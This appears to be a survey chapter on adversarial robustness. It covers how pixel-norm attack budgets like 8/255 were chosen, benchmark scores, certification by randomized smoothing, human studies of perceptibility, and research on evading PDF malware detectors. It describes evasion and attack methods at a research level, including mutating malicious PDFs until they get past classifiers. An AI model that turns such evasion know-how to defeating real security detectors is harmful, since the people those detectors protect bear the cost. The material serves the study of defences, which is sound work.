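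Mądry and colleagues set epsilon at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and gave no reason for either number. They said the set of permitted perturbations should capture how similar two images look, and chose L-infinity because recent work had treated it as a natural measure. They left better measures of similarity to future research. They did identify an upper limit of 0.5, above which an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey that no classifier could recognise. Their MNIST value is below that limit but slightly above the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had defended with the argument about ink.

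The result at a given epsilon depended on how long the attacker searched. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of images correctly without an attack, 56.1% after one gradient sign step, 50.0% after 7 projected steps and 45.8% after 20. On MNIST, accuracy was 95.6% after a single step and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Both MNIST attacks used an epsilon of 0.3, but the second took 2,000 gradient calculations per image instead of one.

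Mądry and colleagues compared their approach to cryptography, where a system needs to resist only attackers with a feasible amount of computing time. They limited the kind of information an attack could use rather than its computing time, and conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better than theirs. As evidence, they started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found no unusually damaging changes. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove that no such changes exist.

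The defence also depended on the epsilon chosen for training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker's limit passed 0.3, which a test at 0.3 alone would not reveal.

### Why a ball is easy to search

The perturbations with a norm of at most epsilon form what mathematicians call a ball, although under L-infinity it is shaped like a cube. Because of this shape, two operations in these attacks require little computation. The first is choosing a step. Once the attacker has the gradient, they can find the most damaging small change with the formulas for a linear classifier, using the gradient in place of the weights.

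The second is projection. Under L-infinity, the program only has to clip each value of the perturbation. Under L2, it scales any perturbation longer than epsilon down to length epsilon, so a perturbation of length 2 shrinks to a quarter of its size when epsilon is 0.5. Both operations take far less time than calculating the gradient.

Other limits on an attacker rarely have such formulas. If an email must still sell the product, no calculation finds the nearest email that does. The tester would have to ask readers after every step, and seven steps for each of 50,000 training examples would require 350,000 answers for each pass through the data. Worst-case training was practical partly because a program could keep each example inside the norm ball with arithmetic, without asking anyone.

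### What 8/255 allows

A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 255. An epsilon of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8, or about 3% of the scale, so each value has up to 17 options. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 values, and the attacker can choose from up to about 10^3,780 different images. The MNIST limit of 0.3 allows a change of up to about 76 on the same scale.

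The same epsilon allows a larger L2 change in a larger image. If all n values change by the full epsilon, the L2 distance is epsilon times the square root of n.

| Image | Number of values | Largest L2 distance at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.88 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 |
| 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 16.2 |

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses the customary L-infinity limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet attacker is half as strong when measured by L-infinity but 3.5 times as strong when measured by L2, because a limit of 4/255 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels allows an L2 change of up to 6.1. The root-mean-square change used by Szegedy and colleagues divides out the number of values, so the ImageNet attacker is again half as strong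 by that measure.

These distances are large compared with those needed to attack an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack made a network assign randomly chosen labels to ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels, with an average L2 distance of 0.96. Even an L-infinity limit of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 8.1 on images of that size.

The two usual limits on CIFAR-10 don't match each other either. The common L2 limit is 0.5, less than a third of the L2 distance of 1.74 that the L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. Spread evenly over the image, an L2 distance of 0.5 changes each value by 2.3 levels, but an attacker could also use all of it to change one colour value by about 128 levels, which the L∞ limit forbids. A defence can therefore score higher under one limit than the other without being more secure in general.

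### Scores at a shared epsilon

Researchers can compare defences at a shared epsilon only if they also use equally strong attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a fast training method at an epsilon of 8/255. The network correctly classified 51.31% of CIFAR-10 images under 50-step projected gradient descent, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, a combination of attacks.

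Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four attacks and has no settings to adjust, so a researcher can't make a defence look better by tuning the attack badly. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that a re-test of more than 50 defended models, done when AutoAttack was new, exposed overstated claims. Such a re-test must use the same limit as the original test. If the original had used 8/255 and the re-test 16/255, a lower score could reflect the larger limit rather than an overstated claim.

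*RobustBench* (2020) turned this test into a public ranking based on more than 120 evaluations. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and aims to show the lowest known accuracy for each model. It ranks models under L-infinity and L2 limits, and against ordinary image corruptions, because these are "the most studied settings in the literature". Carlini and Wagner gave much the same reason for their three norms in 2016. This is a good reason if the aim is comparison, but it is not evidence that people can't see the changes or that attackers would make them.

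The best defences have improved a great deal at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% in 2017. The highest score recorded by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, is 75.28%, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than the one used in 2017. The leading models at the time of that July 2026 survey were:

| Images | Limit | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
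| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 has photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's, but sorts them into 100 classes instead of 10. All four models came from a 2024 paper by Amini and colleagues. Bunzel found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024, so the top scores in 2025 and 2026 were still those of 2024. A June 2026 paper, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, lists a different network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, as first on CIFAR-10. The paper's own tests used a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

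The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 93.6% for the most robust one. The robust model makes about six more errors per hundred of these images in exchange for protection against attacks within 8/255. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the system would face such attacks, which neither accuracy figure measures.

AutoAttack, the standard test, is useful mainly for ranking models trained to withstand it, because ordinary classifiers score so low that they can hardly be compared. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, used weaker attacks for its main results because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without such training below 10% accuracy.

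Researchers still use 8/255 by default, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). They have also built it into tests of AI systems that do research. In one task from *MLS-Bench* (2026), an AI system rewrites a training procedure to raise robust accuracy under an L-infinity limit, but can't change the attacks that determine its score. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can break defences. In one example, a defended model's accuracy falls from 92.3% to 0.1%.

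A model that scores well against attacks under one norm can still be vulnerable under another. *Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the L-infinity ranking and counted an image as correct only if the model withstood attacks under several norms. Accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points on average.

### Certificates and the cost of a mismatched norm

RobustBench generally excludes defences that use randomness, because many of them make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. It makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees, citing the 2019 work of Cohen and colleagues on randomised smoothing as an example. This method certifies that no perturbation below a certain L2 distance can change the model's answer. The guarantee covers attacks that no one has invented yet, whereas AutoAttack can show only that four known attacks failed.

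The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, and p is more than half, the answer can't change within the distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. It is 0 for a share of 50% and about 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.58, above the usual L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

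The formula is simple because the noise spreads equally in all directions, so the effect of moving the image depends only on the L2 distance it moves. The worst case is a network whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. If 99% of the noisy copies are on the correct side, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away. Moving the image that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote splits evenly. Every other network with the same vote tolerates a move at least as long.

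This certificate is much harder to use for an L-infinity limit. The certified L2 distance has to reach the corners of the cube, where every value has changed by the full epsilon. At 8/255, that distance is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for one of 224 by 224 pixels. The tester also has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.8 standard deviations. Certifying 8/255 would then require a σ of at least 0.46 for the small image and 3.2 for the large one. A σ of 3.2 is more than three times the whole range from black to white, and even the smaller ImageNet limit of 4/255 would require 1.6.

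## Whether pixel norms match what people see, 2017 to 2026

A test at a fixed epsilon counts every image within the limit as a valid attack and excludes every image outside it. The test can miss attacks that a person would overlook, because a norm may give a large value to a change that leaves the picture looking much the same. It can also mark a correct answer as an error when a change with a small norm turns the picture into something else. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

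Before anyone tested pixel norms on people, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the L-infinity limit "reasonable but arbitrary", since people also notice how many pixels change. However, it treated the choice of norm as a technical point of little practical importance.

### Rotated and shifted images

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked classifiers by rotating and shifting images. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet). Their strongest attack tried all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, and succeeded if any of them fooled the classifier. The table shows accuracy for ordinary networks and for networks trained to withstand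 L-infinity attacks.

| Images and training | Unaltered | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Training against L-infinity attacks gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 and made the MNIST network easier to fool. Engstrom and colleagues also put each picture on a larger black canvas so that no corners were cut off. The attack still reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost corners don't explain the errors.

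Sharif and colleagues measured two of the altered CIFAR-10 images and found L2 distances of at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual limit, and L-infinity distances of at least 0.87, nearly 28 times the usual limit. Raising epsilon enough to allow these changes would also let an attacker turn every image a uniform grey.

A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, however, so the experiment concerns attackers who need the object to stay recognisable but don't need the change to go unnoticed. Picking the worst of ten random rotations and shifts cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.1%, with ten queries per image and no knowledge of the network. Gradients make a norm ball easy to search, but here a gradient search of 200 steps left accuracy at 62.7%, because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary.

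### The point at which people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested how strong an alteration to an image must be before people notice it. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration step by step, stopping when they could just notice it. They could also step back to the original. The ten kinds of alteration ranged from changing a single colour value to changing all 268,203. Of the 68 participants, 26 failed attention checks, so the analysis covers 42.

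Different alterations of the same photograph became noticeable at very different norms, so a norm does not measure visibility. On the panda photograph, the median L1 distance at which people noticed the change was 8,928 levels for 96 scattered pixels and 1,068,581 for a gradient sign attack, about 120 times as much. The L-infinity distance also varied. On the cat photograph, people noticed a change to a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 levels and a change to a square of 101 by 101 pixels at 12.

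Two alterations of the cat photograph each changed 288 red values by an equal number of levels, so at any given strength they had the same Lp norm for every p. The median participant noticed the changes at 62 levels when they were scattered over the photograph and at 37 when they were around the eyes. No Lp norm can reflect this difference, because none takes account of where the changed pixels are. Among the measures that Sen and colleagues tried, the L3 norm came closest to a constant threshold, though it still varied considerably.

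The panda figures also allow a rough check of the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Dividing the gradient sign attack's L1 distance by the number of values gives an average change of about 4 levels, so the median participant could just detect the attack at about the usual limit. Participants were looking for changes, however, and could return to the original with a few key presses. Someone who sees only the altered photograph would probably notice only a larger change.

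Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

### Small changes that alter the correct answer

Sharif and colleagues tested the opposite failure by asking 399 online participants which digit or object each picture showed. One group saw original images, a second saw images altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw images altered to fool both the network and people. The second and third sets were about equally far from the originals. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

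| Limit | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, just under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the third L0 group, a researcher had redrawn the digits by hand, changing about 35 pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues had set a cap of 112 pixels, which is more than enough to write a different digit. They had tested that cap on volunteers, but only with an attack that wasn't designed to mislead people.

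The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence against the limits now in use because they used larger distances. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual limit of 0.5, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people.

If a small change turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still answers 3 is wrong, but it counts as having resisted the attack under the standard test. Globerson and Roweis's deleted pixels had raised the same problem in 2006. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for such cases on MNIST. For each test digit, their program searched the training images of other digits for a near match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. The L0 version divided the difference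 between the two images into clusters of pixels and kept only the clusters needed to change the digit, which changed a median of 25 pixels. The L-infinity version moved each pixel towards the other digit by at most epsilon. Forty people then labelled the results.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the study with a larger epsilon and with digits that one of them altered by hand. These are the shares of altered images that people assigned to a new digit:

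| Limit | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The shares depend on how many evaluators must agree. Jacobsen and colleagues reported that at least 70% of evaluators chose the same new digit for 48 of the 100 L0 images and 14 of the 100 L-infinity images at 0.3. The figures of 55% and 21% probably count every image for which a new digit got the most votes. Even by the stricter count, the MNIST limit of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues made standard, sometimes allows the correct answer to change.

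Even a valid proof that a network's label won't change doesn't help when an attack changes the digit people see, because the label should then change too. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that a program altered at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess would.

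Training for robustness also seemed to make this failure more common. On the L0 images that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with them 80% of the time and a network trained against L2 attacks agreed 27% of the time. At an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the undefended network agreed 33% of the time and a network trained against such attacks agreed 0% of the time. However, the L-infinity comparison used about 21 images, and Jacobsen and colleagues had reported 0% for an undefended network too. Tramèr and colleagues provided better evidence by training a series of networks with epsilons from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training epsilon rose.

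Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image collection on which networks withstood large changes. Their evidence about photographs comes from limits above the standard ones. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and 32/255 can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) ran a small human evaluation of CIFAR-10 images attacked at the standard 8/255. They estimated that people's accuracy would level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. The best recorded robust accuracy, 75.28%, is still well below that, but a model that reached 100% would be mislabeling some images.

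### Why adjusting epsilon doesn't solve the problem

For any one image, a tester could in principle set epsilon just below the smallest change that alters the correct label, but larger changes to the same image may be harmless. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, replacing the tennis ball in a photograph with a strawberry is an L2 change of 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the whole photograph has an L2 distance of 24.3. An epsilon of 24 therefore allows the strawberry change and rules out the nearly invisible one.

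L2 distance can also fail to match what people see in digits. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives a larger L2 distance, 8.4, even if the digit is still readable. Goodfellow preferred L-infinity because it gives that 7 and 9 a distance of 0.996 and the 0.3 change a distance of only 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show that L-infinity has the same weakness when someone searches for the worst case.

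Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a distance free of both failures would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. Anyone with one labelled example of each class could then classify a new image correctly by choosing the label of the nearest example. The proof does not rule out imperfect distances that do better than Lp norms.

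### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which would stand even if someone found a perfect measure of visibility. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with no detectable change | No compelling case found |
| A given input, visibly altered but with the same content | A pirated boxing match |
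| Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that guards won't question |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

Tests with a small epsilon fit only the first row. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less noticeable attack can be more useful, since it may work for longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can use a visible one or start from a different picture. They also examined other papers' motivating examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras, for instance, would do better to obscure the number plate than to alter it subtly, because a person may review any photograph the software misreads.

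To test how much the assumption matters, they attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, requiring only that the digit stay readable. Their attack left the strokes and nearby pixels alone but could change the rest of the background without limit, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

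In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. At the accuracies in Bunzel's comparison, this would take about 16 tries on average against the most robust CIFAR-10 model and 200 against the best ordinary one, so by this measure the defence makes the attacker's work easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his view. He thought the number of errors matters less than how easily attackers can find and repeat them, and a gradient sign attack finds one almost every time on an undefended network. On this view, the right choice of model depends on who is attacking and how often. The paper reproduces a calculation by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow in which one defended model is better than an undefended one only if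 attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. A second defended model was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

### Other distances and what they cost to compute

Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how much brightness an attack moves and how far, so small shifts of a picture count as small changes. If an attacker moves a single white pixel on a black background, the Wasserstein distance is five times as large for a move of five places as for a move of one. The L2 distance is 1.41 in both cases, because one pixel turns black and another turns white.

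Finding the nearest image within a Wasserstein limit takes much more computation than clipping pixel values. The method in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) repeatedly adjusts two lists of numbers and a multiplier until they converge. In its general form, the calculation uses a distance for every pair of pixels, which is 614,656 distances for an MNIST digit, compared with 784 values to clip under L-infinity. The result is also approximate. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the method returned images well inside the limit, which made the attack much weaker than the limit allowed, so a defence tested with it would look more robust than it is.

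The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images, and gives identical images a score of 1. It is quick to calculate, but Sharif and colleagues found that it can give low scores to images that look alike and high scores to images that don't. A slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 against the original, while pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 that one of them scored against a noisy copy of itself.

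Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a neural network to measure distance. They put both images through the network, rescaled the outputs of its layers, and took the straight-line distance between the two resulting lists:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Here φ(x) is the list of rescaled outputs for image x. The measure, called LPIPS, came from earlier research on image similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues had online participants judge how noticeable seven kinds of alteration were, and found that LPIPS agreed well with those judgements.

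This seems to conflict with Sen and colleagues, who had rejected network-based distances. But they used only the last hidden layer of a different network, and they required every alteration to become noticeable at the same distance, which is a stricter test than correlation. Their result does point to a risk in using network distance to limit attacks. On the macaw, people noticed scattered dots at a median network distance of 1.8 but a projected gradient attack only at 13.6. A limit set at the distance where people notice the dots would have excluded adversarial changes that people couldn't see.

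LPIPS also makes it harder to choose each small step of an attack and to project the result back inside the limit. The best step depends on how each pixel affects every layer's outputs, and computing it exactly means inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each pixel value. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that matrix has about 22.7 billion entries. Laidlaw and colleagues approximated both the step and the projection. Their stronger attack avoided projection during the search by penalising any distance beyond the limit, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, it reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy.

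### Robustness across several distortions

Another option is to test each model against several kinds of distortion, including some not used in its training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argued that any single type simple enough to define is unlikely to cover the distortions that occur in use. Laidlaw and colleagues used five: L2 changes, L-infinity changes, spatial distortions, recolouring, and changes made through JPEG compression. They counted an image as correct only if the model withstood all five attacks.

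Such a test requires five attacks on every image and five budgets in different units. A human study can help set the budgets by showing how strong each distortion must be before people notice it. But the score still depends on which distortions the tester includes.

Training against attacks bounded by a single norm gave little robustness on this test. On ImageNet-100, a network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 0.5% accuracy against the five attacks together, and one trained against L2 attacks kept 12.3%. A network trained with LPIPS, the broader distance, kept 32.5% even though its training included none of the five, so its robustness partly extended to unseen attacks.

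Training on the expected distortion worked better for rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random versions of each training image and trained on the one the network handled worst. This raised the ImageNet network's accuracy against the grid attack from 31.4% to 52.8%, but training took roughly six times as long. Adding L-infinity changes to the rotations lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, so protecting against one did not protect against the other. Laidlaw and colleagues note that training against several attacks at once usually leaves a network less robust to each than training against that attack alone.

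### The case for the norm ball

If epsilon, the norm limit, is small enough that no permitted change alters what the picture shows, every image inside the limit keeps its original label. A program can then check millions of attacked images without asking anyone to label them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm-limited attack as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. Without such a limit, testers need people to label the images. Tramèr and colleagues recruited 40 evaluators to judge a few hundred digits.

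Under the same assumption, a good classifier must be robust inside the ball, as Szegedy and colleagues had reasoned, whether or not any attacker would bother to make the change. Carlini and colleagues list two reasons for such tests that don't depend on an attacker: to measure how far machines still fall short of people, and to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, while a deliberate search for the worst case may find one quickly. A norm can serve both purposes without measuring effort or visibility, as long as the changes are harmless. That condition clearly fails for some MNIST digits at 0.3, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it fails for some photographs at 8/255.

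Norms also help make claims precise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the network. A claim to withstand "imperceptible" changes is harder to refute, because the two sides would first have to agree on who is looking and for how long. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack has to stay within the defence's stated limit. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack with a larger L2 distance doesn't refute the claim, even if its L-infinity distance is tiny, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use.

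Gilmer and colleagues replied that the best methods had simply optimised the norm-based score, and that the hoped-for carry-over had not appeared. Laidlaw and colleagues' figures of 0.5% and 12.3% support this, at least for the methods of 2020. Research on norm limits has continued. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) cites Sharif and colleagues' study. Gilmer and colleagues asked anyone claiming a security benefit to name at least one real system and show what its attackers can do, and anyone else to give a different reason for the limit. They did not ask researchers to give up small perturbations altogether.

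## Feature budgets tested against working malware and fraud, 2014 to 2026

Malware detectors are the kind of system Gilmer and colleagues asked for, one with real attackers who have a reason to alter the input. Criminals try to get malicious files past these detectors, and an altered file is useful to them only if it still runs. Researchers can therefore test whether a defence built around a feature budget blocks malware that still runs.

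### Features that change together

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that estimates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. PDFrate computes 202 features from the raw bytes of a file, and many of them depend on each other. If a file gives its author's name in 5 lower-case letters and an attacker adds 10 more, the counts of lower-case letters and of characters in the name both rise to 15. The file also gets bigger, and the features that record the relative positions of certain keywords change.

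An attacker working in feature space, directly on the list of numbers, could raise the first number and leave the rest unchanged. The list would then describe a 5-character name containing 15 lower-case letters, which no PDF file can have. Even when a matching file exists, the list alone doesn't show how to build it.

Norms are also a poor measure of changes that are possible. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that an attacker can insert any number of instructions that do nothing, which can change the features a great deal while leaving the malware working. Removing a single JavaScript tag barely changes the features but can disable the attack.

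### PDF files that had to keep working

Šrndić and Laskov inserted dummy content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts. The attack was limited by which features insertion could change, with no limit on the distance between the original and altered files. The attacker could freely set about a sixth of the features and could only increase another sixth. The attack reduced the scores of 100 malicious files from almost 100% to a median of about 33%. An attacker who also knew the type of classifier and had its training data reduced the median only slightly further, to about 28%.

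Whether a score of 33% gets a file through depends on the detector's threshold. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) gives the usual threshold as 50%, which would let through at least half of the attacked files. A threshold of 20% would have caught at least half of them. PDFrate's designers said that any threshold between 20% and 80% gave about the same accuracy on ordinary files, because nearly all of them score close to 0 or 100%. The success rate in this test therefore depends heavily on a setting that makes little difference to ordinary files, although attackers could respond to a lower threshold by aiming for lower scores.

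PDFrate's designers had also proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked only if the real attack matched the expected one exactly. Otherwise detection accuracy fell below 10%.

Most earlier tests, including Biggio and colleagues' 2013 experiment with PDF keywords, had let the attacker add content but not remove it. Xu, Qi and Evans dropped this rule and instead ran each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated computer, to see whether the malicious behaviour survived. Their program inserted, deleted and swapped parts of a malicious PDF at random and had the detector score each new version. It kept the most promising versions, replaced the broken ones and made further changes.

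For each of the 500 malicious files it started from, the program found a working version that evaded a copy of PDFrate. It did the same against Hidost, a detector designed to resist evasion. Hidost's designers had reported that their strongest simulated attack raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. But Tong and colleagues later found that the program had computed the wrong features in the Hidost test. With the error corrected, Hidost withstood the attack on 16 of their 100 test files.

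In this kind of test, any file that still does the harm counts as a valid attack, however much its features have changed, but the number of attempts is limited. Tong and colleagues, using the original settings, allowed 48 versions per round for up to 20 rounds, or about 960 versions of each starting file. The attacker has to get a score for each version from the real detector or a copy. Xu and colleagues found that a sequence of changes that worked on one file often worked on others, which reduces the work per file.

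Grosse and colleagues attacked Android malware detection in 2016 without building the altered apps. As Tong and colleagues describe it, the attack changed only an app's list of features, and it could only add features that did not interfere with those already present. This compromise makes it likely that a working app exists for each altered list, and it avoids running every version in a sandbox.

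### Training on priced changes, testing on working files

Tong and colleagues tested whether a detector trained against a simple feature-space attacker can stop files that really work. Their simulated attacker looks for the list of features x that minimises

suspicion score of x + λ × (L2 distance from the original)².

For yes-or-no features, the squared L2 distance is the number of features changed. With λ at 0.005, the value used for most tests, each change adds a penalty of 0.005, so the attacker makes it only if it lowers the score by more than that. This is like Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 game with the same penalty for every feature, except that the attacker has no fixed gain and keeps making changes that lower the score by more than the penalty.

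They applied this attack to every malicious file in the training data, added the altered lists as malware, retrained the detector, and repeated the process. They then attacked the retrained detector with Xu and colleagues' program, starting from 100 malicious PDFs. For comparison, they trained detectors on working files that the same program had produced from 40 other PDFs.

The test covered four detectors. SL2013 and its successor Hidost record which parts a PDF contains and how they are linked. (Xu and colleagues had attacked SL2013 but called it Hidost.) The other two were copies of PDFrate, which uses a file's content and details such as its author and size. One copy used numerical features, and the other recorded only whether each feature was zero. The table shows the percentage of the 100 files for which the program found no version that evaded the detector.

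| Detector | Features | No defence | Trained on priced feature changes | Trained on working attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 961 | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFrate, numerical | 135 | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFrate, yes-or-no | 135 | 100% | 100% | not needed |

For PDFrate, training against the simple attacker, with a penalty on each change, worked slightly better than training on real attacks. After the same kind of training, an attacker could still evade the two structure-based detectors with 38 and 30 of the 100 files. The penalty per unit of change was the same in each case, so the difference must come from what the features record.

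The yes-or-no version of PDFrate needed no defence against this program, which surprised Tong and colleagues. One possible reason is that the program uses small improvements in the score to guide its search. Slightly raising a keyword's count can lower the numerical version's score, but it changes nothing in a version that records only whether the keyword is present.

Training on penalized changes also made the detectors miss more malware on ordinary files when they were set to raise very few false alarms. For SL2013, reducing λ from 0.05 to 0.005, which lowers the penalty on the attacker's changes, gave slightly more protection but noticeably worse results on ordinary files.

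### A few features the attacker can't change

Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone stops the malware from working. One example is the link that makes a PDF run a script when someone opens it. Their automated procedure found 8 conserved features in SL2013, 7 in Hidost and 4 in the yes-or-no version of PDFrate. They then repeated the training with the same attacker and the same λ, but did not let the attacker change these features. In Nelson and colleagues' cost formula, this correction gives the conserved features an infinite cost.

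A correction to about one feature in 760 raised the share of files that SL2013 withstood from 62% to 87%, closing nearly three quarters of its gap to training on working attacks. For Hidost, the share rose from 70% to 100%. Results on ordinary files also improved. Without the correction, the simulated attacker could delete the script that does the harm, and the detector would then learn to flag files that contain no such script.

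The usual statistical methods don't reliably find conserved features, because they look for whatever best separates malicious files from harmless ones. When Tong and colleagues had such a method choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. A missing author name, for example, can be a good sign of malware because criminals don't bother to fill it in, but they could easily start. An expert's shorter list can also fail. Protecting only the features related to JavaScript gave 100% for SL2013 but 53% for Hidost, which was worse than protecting none.

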